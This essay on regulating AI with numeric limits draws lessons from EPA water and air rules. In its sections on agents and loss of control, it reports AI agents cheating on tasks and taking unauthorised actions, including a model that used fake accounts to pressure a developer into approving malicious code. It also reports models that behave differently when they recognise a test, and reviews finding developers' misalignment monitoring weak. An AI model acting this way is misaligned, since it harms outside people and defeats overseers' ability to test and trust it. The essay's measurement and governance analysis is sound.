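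Lead is unusual because EPA chose a treatment technique instead of a limit even though any competent laboratory can measure it. Accurate measurement was not enough to justify a limit because suppliers control only part of the lead in a tap sample. Most lead gets into the water after it leaves the plant, often from householders' pipes, and the reading depends on how long the water has stood in them. Under the 1991 rule, suppliers sample taps in high-risk homes. If more than 10 percent of samples exceed 15 micrograms per litre, the supplier must take further steps, such as making the water less corrosive, but the high reading is not itself a violation.

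The Clean Water Act has a similar rule for discharges. EPA's regulations let a permit require management practices, such as covering a salt pile or sweeping a yard before it rains, where numeric limits are infeasible. In 1977 a federal appeals court ruled that EPA could not exempt whole classes of point sources from permits just because numeric limits were hard to set. So when a risk can't be measured well enough for a numeric limit, the obligation remains but takes another form, such as required practices.

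### Testing a mixture on water fleas

Factory waste water can contain hundreds of chemicals, most of them without a limit of their own, and some are more poisonous in combination. Whole-effluent toxicity testing measures the mixture by its effect on animals. A technician dilutes the waste water to several strengths, puts young water fleas or minnows into each, and keeps another group in clean water for comparison. The short version of the test lasts up to four days and finds the concentration that kills half the animals. If that concentration is 25 percent waste water, the score is 100 ÷ 25 = 4 toxic units, and a permit can cap that score. In the week-long version, the technician also counts the fleas' offspring or weighs the minnows.

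If too many animals die in the clean water, the laboratory discards the result and repeats the test. EPA also sent identical samples to many laboratories to see whether their results agreed. Fewer than 5 percent of the tests on harmless samples wrongly indicated toxicity, though estimates from the water flea reproduction test typically varied by about a third. A federal appeals court upheld the methods in 2004.

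This test is the closest thing in water law to a capability evaluation, because it shows what a complicated mixture does without explaining why. It has two advantages over AI testing. The fleas change little from one decade to the next, and water testing has no equivalent of the AI models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

These cases suggest four questions to ask before writing a numeric limit:

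- Is there an agreed definition of the quantity, so that two people would count the same thing?
- Does the test give about the same result when someone else repeats it?
- Does anyone know how much harm a given amount does?
- Does the measurement take place where the harm arises, or at a point with a known connection to it?

The table applies them to five quantities that AI legislators might want to limit, with the oxygen demand of sewage as a comparison.

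| Quantity | Agreed definition | Repeatable result | Known link to harm | Measured where harm arises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen demand of sewage | Yes | Yes, within known error | Yes, though it varies by river | Nearly, at the pipe |
| Training compute | Yes | Yes for the developer; outsiders can only estimate | Loose | No, in the data centre before release |
| Help with biological weapons | Partly; it depends on who gets help and with what | Good for question tests, poor for laboratory trials | Partly | No, testers use harmless substitutes |
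| Cyberattack ability | For a given exercise, but not in general | Moderate, with few attempts | Partly; it depends on the defenders | Partly, on copies of networks |
| Agents' cheating or unauthorised action | Only within a fixed set of scenarios | Within the set, but not across sets | Partly; severity varies widely | Sometimes, in logs of real use |
| Loss of control | No | No | No; there is no record of catastrophes to learn from | No |

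### Compute, biology and hacking

A developer can measure its own training compute with little error, but outsiders' estimates are much rougher. The research group Epoch AI considers even its most confident estimates accurate only to within a factor of three. If it estimates that a model was trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 2 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26, a range that includes the American threshold.

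The bigger weakness is the link to harm, since compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. This matters less for a coverage threshold, where an error means that one company files unnecessary reports and another fails to file reports it should. A numeric limit on compute would block some harmless models and allow some dangerous ones, and there is nothing like the chlorine table to justify the figure.

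For biology, testers have measured both what models know and what people manage to do with them, and the two measurements suggest different conclusions. Götting and colleagues' *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in a virology laboratory. Expert virologists averaged about 22 percent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, scored about 44 percent and beat 94 percent of the experts. Anyone with the questions can repeat the test, but it measures only knowledge, and a terrorist group would also need people who can do the laboratory work.

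*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial that came closer to this. In a real laboratory, 153 novices worked on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus. Researchers randomly assigned them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the core sequence, which is no real difference. Pooling the separate tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success by about 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

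Suppose a law prohibited any model that more than doubles a novice's chance of success. The trial could not have shown whether those models broke it, because the range includes both a modest hindrance and well over a doubling. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many people. With 600 novices and the same central estimate, the range would be about 1.0 to 1.9, and the models would pass. But the developers would have replaced them by the time the results were in, and newer models may well help more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October 2026 that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints his reply in full.

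Companies have not settled on definitions for their own use either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for two of the three dangers it covers: the development of novel biological and chemical weapons, and the automation of AI research. A legislator can't easily copy a threshold that a company revises twice a year, even if the company has good reasons for revising it.

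Cyberattack ability is easier to observe, because a test can have a clear endpoint. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten times against a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over. The model completed all 32 steps in three of the ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Even with a precise rate, the drafter would have to decide how many attempts the limit should account for, because attackers can try again. At 30 percent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent. The simulated network also had no one defending it, so the result is better evidence about weakly protected companies than about a bank with a security team on duty.

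To enforce a limit on ability, a regulator also needs an upper bound on what a model can do, and the tests are becoming too easy to provide one. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model still struggled with some nuanced instructions, but it solved tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR could not establish the bound. These were programming and research tasks rather than attacks, but a hacking test that becomes too easy would also show only the minimum a model can do.

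For the successor, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. A sewage plant's staff also take their own samples, but they follow a standard method, so an inspector who doubts a figure can test a sample from the same pipe.

### Counting unauthorised actions

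An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Agents sometimes cheat on a task or do things nobody allowed them to do, and the rate of such behaviour seems suited to a numeric limit. Gray Swan, a security company, has published cheating rates that range from under 1 percent to over 60 percent, depending on the model. However, rates from different sources are difficult to compare.

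In AISI's test of Mythos 5, the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is 21 percent of runs, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 10 to 36 percent. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one of the nine runs, in which the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code.

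Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives very different figures for a related kind of behaviour. The company searched its records for cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. A fourth was in a batch of transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents and no others as serious, or one in 120 million.

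All three rates are calculated correctly, but they differ because they use different definitions of an opportunity and an incident. Every run in AISI's test had internet access and a reason to use it, while most of the 481 million transcripts probably offered no chance to attack anyone. AISI's nine cases also include any unsanctioned action that affected outsiders. If a law allowed unauthorised action in at most one in 10,000 runs, AISI's rate would be 2,000 times the limit, while both of Anthropic's would be well below it. The drafter would have to specify the tasks, tools, safeguards and severity, and the limit would then cover only behaviour in those tests.

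### What 30,000 clean tests would show

Even a well-defined failure rate takes a lot of testing to establish when the rate is low. Suppose that a safeguard fails with probability p on each attempt and that attempts are independent, so that one result tells the tester nothing about the next. The chance of no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. A tester who sees no failures wants the highest p that remains plausible, and the usual convention is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

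(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So

p ≈ 3 / n

If a safeguard passes all 100 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent. If all 43 of AISI's runs had finished without a failure, they would have shown only that the rate was below about 7 percent. To show that a safeguard fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, as in the hypothetical limit from the first section, a tester needs 3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000 attempts without a failure. If the safeguard fails once, the tester needs about 47,000 attempts.

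Even a good safeguard can easily fail this test. If the true failure rate is one in 20,000, half the limit, 30,000 attempts will produce 1.5 failures on average. The chance of seeing none is only 22 percent, so a developer that complies with the law would usually fail the test. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about one in 585,000, nearly 60 times better than the limit. The drafter can reverse the burden of proof and require the regulator to show that the rate is above one in 10,000, but then a bad safeguard will pass whenever there are too few attempts to show this.

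The same arithmetic applies to the search for incidents. Anthropic's wide scan found all four incidents the company already knew about. That is reassuring, but a scan that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen.

Computers can run 30,000 tests quickly, but the upper bound assumes that the tests are independent, and they usually aren't. Testers usually write a few hundred attacks and produce the rest by rewording them, and a safeguard that withstands one version will probably withstand the next. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of variants of each idea and r is how strongly the variants' results are correlated, from 0 to 1. With 300 ideas, 100 variants of each and r = 0.5, the divisor is 50.5. The 30,000 tests then give about as much information as 600 independent ones, and the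 upper bound is about one in 200 instead of one in 10,000.

The test sample also has to resemble what will happen after release, and more testing doesn't ensure that. A treatment plant can sample its own river, but an AI developer has to guess what attackers will try, and attackers look for whatever the developer missed. Once someone finds a wording that gets past the safeguard, they will use it every time and may post it online, so a failure that occurred in one in 10,000 test attempts could occur in most real ones. Users also connect models to new tools after release. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that frontier systems' abilities depend on prompting and tools, and judge the existing methods for anticipating misuse immature.

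The definition of success matters as much as the sample. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8 percent, which raised their failure rate from about 3 percent to about 14 percent. Among all 18 models, the gap between what a model got right at least once and what it got right every time ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

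Those figures don't describe ordinary use either, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries. That was sensible for finding weaknesses, but if a legal limit relied on such a test, the choice of questions would largely determine the failure rate. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from questions about images, so a test with fewer image questions would have made the same models look more reliable.

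A drafter would need one measure for safeguards and another for dangerous abilities. A safeguard has to work every time, so the relevant measure is how consistently it works. For a dangerous ability, it is whether the model succeeds at least once in as many tries as an attacker can make.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' wishes in ways that people cannot stop or reverse. Nobody can count catastrophes of this kind, so developers argue from indirect evidence. Anthropic's August report makes a chain of claims about misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that the developer did not intend. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects everything it does without the company knowing. If a model did, Anthropic considers safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

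Such words are hard to turn into a limit. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 percent and expects the safeguards to fail 20 percent of the time. The risk from this path is then 0.2 percent. Another reader, who takes the same words to mean 5 percent and 45 percent, gets 2.25 percent, about eleven times as much. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the rating was "low".

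In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

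The review was fairly light, by its own description, and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing. The objection about detection matters most for a legal limit, because a gauge that shows "low" when the risk is low, but might also show "low" when the risk is high, can't be used to decide whether someone has broken the law. METR (2026) had raised a similar objection in March, when its main disagreement with an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6 was about how sensitive the company's alignment tests were. An argument that rests on a model's limited abilities also gets weaker with each more capable model.

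Access to more data does not necessarily produce agreement. In November METR published a review of another part of the August report, on whether AI could speed up AI research so much that people could no longer oversee it. This time Anthropic had shared a great deal of private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the private evidence. Much of it could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,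 so no third party can repeat the assessment.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk about auditors verifying safety commitments, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model safer or only better at those tests. If she is right, developers should have to publish their evidence before anyone sets a limit, just as English sewers needed monitors before anyone could argue about how often they overflowed.

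### The case for modelling the risk

Some researchers think this is too pessimistic, because engineers have estimated the probability of disasters that had never happened. Their model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study. Its analysts could not rely on a count of past meltdowns, so they broke a meltdown into smaller events, such as a pump failing or an operator missing an alarm, then estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes how this method could work for AI and the obstacles to using it.

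Two leading proposals for measuring a risk are scenario-based estimation and Bayesian networks. In scenario-based estimation, analysts write out the steps from an AI model's ability to a particular harm and estimate how likely and how severe each path is. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events in which the probability of each depends on the ones before it. It is useful because analysts can update it with new evidence. Suppose experts think there is a 50 percent chance that a model could guide a novice through a dangerous procedure. A laboratory trial then gives a result that is three times as likely if the model could not do this as if it could. The odds move from 1:1 to 1:3, so the estimate falls to 25 percent, and the change carries through to every later step.

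The weak point of these risk estimates is their inputs. In a simple example with invented figures, between 1 and 10 groups a year attempt a biological attack, the model could supply the missing knowledge in 5 to 50 percent of cases, the groups get past its safeguards in 1 to 20 percent, and the rest of the plot works in 1 to 10 percent. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.000005 attacks a year, and multiplying the high ends gives 0.1, which is 20,000 times as many. Simulations that draw values from within each range produce a narrower spread, since all four inputs are unlikely to be extreme at once, but the middle of that spread still depends on expert guesses that nobody can check against past attacks.

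Supporters of modelling reply, reasonably, that a result can be useful without being accurate. In the example, a safeguard that halves the chance of getting past the AI model's defences halves the risk on that path, whether the total is one in ten or one in 200,000. Modelling also shows which assumption matters most, and so what to test next. The reactor study's ranking of dangers was informative even though its overall probability was not solid enough to rely on. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, after reviewers found that the analysts had understated the uncertainty in their numbers. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a small leak that its operators misread. The study had identified both small leaks and human error as important sources of risk.

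Risk is harder to measure for AI than for a reactor. Jackson and colleagues write that the classical method assumes analysts can list most of the ways a system can fail, while general-purpose models work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. One adaptation they describe gives risk levels in bands, with the assumptions written out, instead of a single probability. Such bands might support a rule requiring extra safeguards in the highest band, but they would be a poor basis for a fine because a developer could dispute the assumptions behind every step.

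A risk threshold would also need a figure for acceptable risk to compare the estimate with, and companies have barely begun to supply one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A company that adopted the best practice found on each point would score 75 percent on governance but only 39 percent on analysing and evaluating risk. Some of the researchers belong to SaferAI, which also helped write the paper on risk modelling, so they have a stake in the method. Still, their scores suggest that companies could improve their governance now by copying one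 another, but that improving their risk analysis would partly require new methods.

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already commit to modelling systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, which the code does not define. A legislator could make that duty more useful by requiring developers to publish their modelling steps, their estimates and the reasons for them. Other experts could then dispute particular figures, and regulators would learn how much the estimates differ before anyone tried to turn one into a limit.

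## Setting the number

A drafter who has found something measurable still has to choose a limit. Environmental regulators have usually started from what well-run plants already achieve, how much risk to people is acceptable, or how much pollution a river can take. The same discharge pipe can get very different limits depending on which of these they start from.

### What good plants achieve

To set a technology-based limit, EPA collects test results from plants that run the right treatment properly. It calculates each plant's long-term average and how much its results vary from day to day. The variation matters because a storm or a cold week can upset even an excellent plant. If the limit equaled the average, a good plant with typical variation would violate it on about 39 percent of days.

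EPA therefore sets the limit at a level that such a plant would rarely exceed. Test results can't fall below zero, and a few are very high, so EPA usually assumes a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the results follow a bell curve. It measures variation by the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the average. In its 1991 manual on toxic discharges, EPA tells permit writers to assume a CV of 0.6 when they have fewer than ten results.

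The formula for the highest permitted daily result is:

daily maximum = long-term average × exp(zσ − σ²/2), where σ² = ln(1 + CV²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms, and z sets how rarely a good plant should exceed the limit. For the 99th percentile, z is 2.326. The term σ²/2 is there because a few very high results pull the average above the middle of the distribution. With a long-term average of 10 milligrams per litre and a CV of 0.6, the steps are:

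1. σ² = ln(1 + 0.36) = 0.3075, so σ = 0.5545.
2. zσ − σ²/2 = 2.326 × 0.5545 − 0.1537 = 1.136.
3. exp(1.136) = 3.11, so the daily maximum is about 31 milligrams per litre.

Permits usually limit the monthly average as well. An average of four samples varies less than a single sample because high and low results partly cancel out, so the formula uses CV²/4 instead of CV². EPA typically uses the 95th percentile for this limit, which makes z 1.645.

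1. σ² = ln(1 + 0.36/4) = 0.0862, so σ = 0.2936.
2. zσ − σ²/2 = 1.645 × 0.2936 − 0.0431 = 0.440.
3. exp(0.440) = 1.55, so the monthly limit is about 15.5 milligrams per litre.

A limit like 15.5 only needs its decimal place so that an operator and an inspector know where the line is. The figure can seem falsely precise because it depends partly on EPA's choice of percentile. If EPA used the 99th percentile for the monthly average too, the limit would be 19, and no natural fact makes one figure more correct than the other. A drafter should publish the calculation along with the limit, so that anyone who objects to the limit can see which input to dispute.

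Another common complaint, that a plant has no reason to improve once it meets the limit, is partly wrong because discharges vary. A plant that averages exactly 10 would still violate the monthly limit one month in twenty. Cutting its average to 8, with the same CV, would reduce that to less than one month in a hundred. The economists Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found in 2008 that the effect of fines on neighbouring paper mills, described earlier, extended to the many mills that already discharged less than their permits allowed.

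The complaint is right about a plant that could get down to 3 at little cost, because the permit doesn't reward it for doing so. Germany has charged for discharges since 1981, on top of its limits, and a plant pays less if it commits to staying well below its permitted level. The American air-toxics law instead bases its limits on the best-performing plants. Existing plants must at least match the average of the best 12 percent of their industry, or of the best five plants if the industry has fewer than 30. New plants must match the best-controlled similar plant.

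### Trying the method on cheating agents

In early December 2026 Gray Swan, the security company whose cheating rates appeared in the previous section, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. These rates can illustrate how EPA's approach to setting a limit might work for AI, though neither Gray Swan nor any regulator has proposed such a limit.

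Suppose a law required 500 test runs per model, 20 in each scenario. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8 percent, so a limit based on Astra alone would start from 4 expected cheats. The lognormal formula doesn't suit a count of failures, so the allowance for bad luck has to come from the binomial distribution, which describes how often an event with a fixed probability happens in a given number of tries. A model as good as Astra would cheat 9 times or fewer in about 99 percent of such tests, so the limit would be 9 in 500, or 1.8 percent.

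A more lenient drafter might average Astra's cheating rate with those of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The average is 4.3 percent, or 21.5 cheats in 500 runs. The standard deviation is √(500 × 0.043 × 0.957), or about 4.5, so the limit would be 21.5 + 2.326 × 4.5, or about 32 cheats in 500 runs (6.4 percent).

| Model | Cheating rate | Against a limit of 1.8% | Against a limit of 6.4% |
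|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Meets it | Meets it |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Exceeds it | Meets it |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Exceeds it | Exceeds it |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Exceeds it | Exceeds it |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Exceeds it | Exceeds it |

Gemini 4 Neon fails a limit that its own score helped to set. The arithmetic is correct, and the same thing can happen to plants. The choice of reference group had the largest effect on the limit, changing it by a factor of more than three.

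Neither limit would mean anything on another test, because a cheating rate depends on which scenarios the test includes. Suppose a model cheats in 20.5 percent of runs in five tempting scenarios and never in the other twenty, for an average of 4.1 percent. If the testers add 25 scenarios in which it never cheats, the average drops to about 2 percent, and if they keep only the five tempting ones, it rises to 20.5 percent, though the model hasn't changed. Cheating rates have no unit like the milligram, which is the same at every sewage plant and so lets EPA take a figure for suspended solids from plants in Ohio and apply it in Oregon.

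EPA also knows which equipment achieved its figure, so a plant that misses the limit can buy the same settling tank. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly why Astra cheats so rarely. Google had one model at 8 percent and another at 62.8 percent, so it either couldn't or didn't give both the same treatment. A limit of this kind could work for one fixed set of scenarios, run by one body, if companies had a known way to comply. At present, most developers would have to get closer to OpenAI's rate without knowing how.

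### An acceptable risk of cancer

A regulator can also base a limit on how much harm is tolerable, without at first considering what plants achieve. American air-toxics law does this as a second step. EPA first sets technology-based limits for an industry, then has to check within eight years how much cancer risk remains.

EPA uses two cancer-risk benchmarks from its 1989 rule on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. It generally presumes that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 is acceptable for the person most exposed to a plant's emissions. It then tries to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million, and at this stage it may weigh cost and feasibility. In 1990 Congress wrote the one-in-a-million figure into the law as the trigger for considering stricter limits.

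EPA converts an acceptable risk into a concentration by dividing it by the risk per unit of exposure. It estimates that breathing 1 microgram of benzene per cubic metre for a lifetime causes between 2.2 and 7.8 extra cancers per million people. A risk of 1 in 10,000 is 100 per million, so the corresponding concentration is between about 13 (100 ÷ 7.8) and 45 (100 ÷ 2.2) micrograms per cubic metre. For a risk of 1 in a million, the range is 0.13 to 0.45. A model of how the wind spreads the gas then gives the amount a plant can release before the air its nearest neighbours breathe reaches that concentration.

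False precision is a more serious worry here than it was for the sewage limit, because the benzene estimate alone varies by a factor of 3.5 and the wind model adds further error. EPA therefore treats 1 in 10,000 as a benchmark, not a rigid line, and also considers how many people are exposed and how uncertain the estimates are. The enforceable limit applies to emissions or equipment at the plant, so the parties argue about cancer models once, when EPA writes the rule, rather than in every enforcement case. An AI law could use a risk threshold in the same way. Officials would have to start from the threshold and explain any departure, while inspectors would check something easier to observe.

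Someone also has to decide whether a risk of 1 in 10,000 is acceptable, because measurement can't settle that. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled in a vinyl chloride case that EPA had to determine an acceptable risk, without considering cost, before adding a margin of safety. The court also said that "safe" does not mean free of risk. EPA then published four possible approaches, took public comments and chose the benchmarks in 1989. Congress endorsed the result the following year. People may still disagree with the figure, but they know who chose it and had a chance to object.

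In other dangerous industries, too, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and operators have to show that they meet it, as Behrens and Özcan explain in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. Their examples include a figure of 1 in 10,000 per year for severe damage to an American reactor's core and a French figure ten times stricter. Britain's nuclear regulator relies more on the general principle that operators must reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, and it judges each plant separately. For AI, Behrens and Özcan found that companies mainly govern themselves.

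A drafter can't apply one of these numbers to AI unchanged. If 200 people living near a chemical plant each face a 1 in 10,000 lifetime risk of cancer, the expected toll is 0.02 cancers. If an AI system exposed all 340 million Americans to a 1 in 10,000 lifetime risk of death, the expected toll would be 34,000 deaths, and they might all come in one event. The cancer benchmark is meant to protect the most exposed person from a local hazard, whereas a limit on AI catastrophes would have to account for the risk to the whole population.

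### What the river can absorb

Under the Clean Water Act, if a river still violates a state's water quality standard after other controls, the state calculates how much of a pollutant the river can carry and still meet the standard. The law calls this amount a total maximum daily load. The state divides it among pipes, runoff and natural background, and holds part back as a margin of safety.

Suppose the standard for a metal is 0.05 milligrams per litre. In a dry summer the river brings 10 cubic metres of water a second past the town, already carrying 0.02 milligrams per litre. The paper mill and the slaughterhouse together add 1 cubic metre a second. The river below them can carry 0.05 × 11 = 0.55 grams of the metal a second, or about 47.5 kilograms a day, and still meet the standard. Upstream sources already account for 17.3 kilograms of that, which leaves 30.2. If the state reserves 3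 kilograms as a safety margin, the two plants have 27.2 kilograms a day to share.

This calculation does not depend on what the plants can afford or what equipment exists. If the water reached the plants already at 0.05 milligrams per litre, they would have to discharge at 0.05 or less, even if no factory had ever done so. A plant on a large, clean river might get a limit it could meet without any effort, which is why Congress also requires technology-based limits everywhere.

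The state also has to decide how to divide the 27.2 kilograms. It could give each plant half, give more to the plant with the higher treatment costs, or make the newcomer take what is left. All of these options keep the river equally clean. When EPA set a limit for the Chesapeake Bay in 2010, it had to divide about 186 million pounds of nitrogen a year among six states and the District of Columbia.

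AI law has nothing like the river standard yet, but if it did, how the permitted risk was divided among developers would matter. If a country accepted at most a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of an AI catastrophe, but allowed each of five developers that much risk, the total would be nearly 1 in 2,000. To stay within the national limit, each could have only 1 in 50,000, and a sixth developer would reduce everyone's share. A separate limit for each model has the same weakness, because companies keep releasing models.

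### From a risk threshold to a safeguard

The most developed proposal for AI uses an acceptable level of risk to set limits that companies can test. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that a company first define a risk threshold, such as a maximum increase in the probability that criminals using its system cause a given amount of damage. The company then builds a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI system to that harm. It uses the model to help identify the capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which the risk would become too high, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. From then on the company mostly tests for abilities, which are easier to measure than risk.

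The earlier example of a biological attack, with single invented figures instead of ranges, shows how the steps fit together. Suppose the threshold is a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that depends on the model's help. Experts think that two groups a year will attempt one and that, once a group has the knowledge, the rest of the plot works 1 percent of the time. Let k be the chance that the model can supply the missing knowledge and s the chance that a group gets past the safeguards. Then:

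yearly risk ≈ 2 × k × s × 0.01 = 0.02 × k × s

To keep this at or below 0.0001, k × s must be no more than 0.005. With no safeguards, s is 1, so the capability threshold is a k of 0.5 percent. If a model can supply the knowledge in 5 percent of cases, its safeguards can fail at most 10 percent of the time. If it can do so in 50 percent of cases, they can fail at most 1 percent of the time. Testers can try to measure k and s, but nobody can test for a yearly probability of attack.

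If the experts are wrong and ten groups a year make an attempt, all these safeguards need to be five times better. Koessler and her coauthors agree that estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable. They argue that companies should therefore use risk thresholds to inform their capability thresholds but not to determine them, and should give risk thresholds more weight only if the estimates improve. For this indirect use, they cite the precedent of US nuclear regulators, who use risk thresholds to work out which safety measures are adequate. Aviation uses risk thresholds more directly. In the United States, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

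A risk threshold can be useful even if it decides nothing by itself. A company that picks its capability threshold first can choose one that its next model happens to pass, and then describe the remaining risk as acceptable. If it has already published a risk threshold of 1 in 10,000, it has to explain which assumption makes the new model fit. Koessler and colleagues list this protection against motivated reasoning among the benefits of risk thresholds, but also warn that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates.

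A threshold in this form still gives companies some financial reason to improve their safeguards. In the example, a company that halves s can release a model with twice the k. The public gets a more capable model but no reduction in risk, because the added capability offsets the better safeguards. If legislators want the risk to fall, they have to lower the threshold.

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define the thresholds. Doing so involves weighing harms against benefits and deciding how much the cost of safeguards should count and how to handle uncertainty. An AI company has no special knowledge of how much risk the public would accept in exchange for better medicines, and it profits from a high limit. But it knows more than any regulator about how its models behave. It therefore makes sense for government to set the acceptable risk and for companies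 to propose and defend the capability thresholds that follow from it.

### The numbers companies have stated

Sixteen companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". They could define these thresholds by what a model can do, by estimated risk or in other ways, and most chose what a model can do. Companies have said little about how much risk they would accept, which is why Stelling and colleagues scored them so low on that point.

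Some frameworks contain numbers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework describes severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This gives a risk threshold's severity but not its probability. xAI's August 2025 framework went further by limiting the company to deploying models that answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on subjects such as biological weapons.

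xAI's framework does not derive its 1 in 20 figure from an acceptable level of harm, so a reader can't tell whether the figure is strict or lax. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, someone who tried 14 phrasings of a question would have about an even chance of getting an answer. Whether that matters depends on how much the answer helps, and estimating that would require a risk model.

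The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for more structure but also sets no figures. Developers that sign it must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They choose where the tiers begin. They may add estimates of risk, and they must allow a safety margin. In the river example, this would be like requiring each mill to set its own limit and leave a margin below it, without setting a standard for the river.

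### California's proposed cap on computing power

On December 7, 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would put a numeric limit on AI development itself. The legislative session does not start in earnest until January. The bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it would cap the share of computing power a developer can devote to this work and make companies wait before using a new model internally to train others. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but did not name them.

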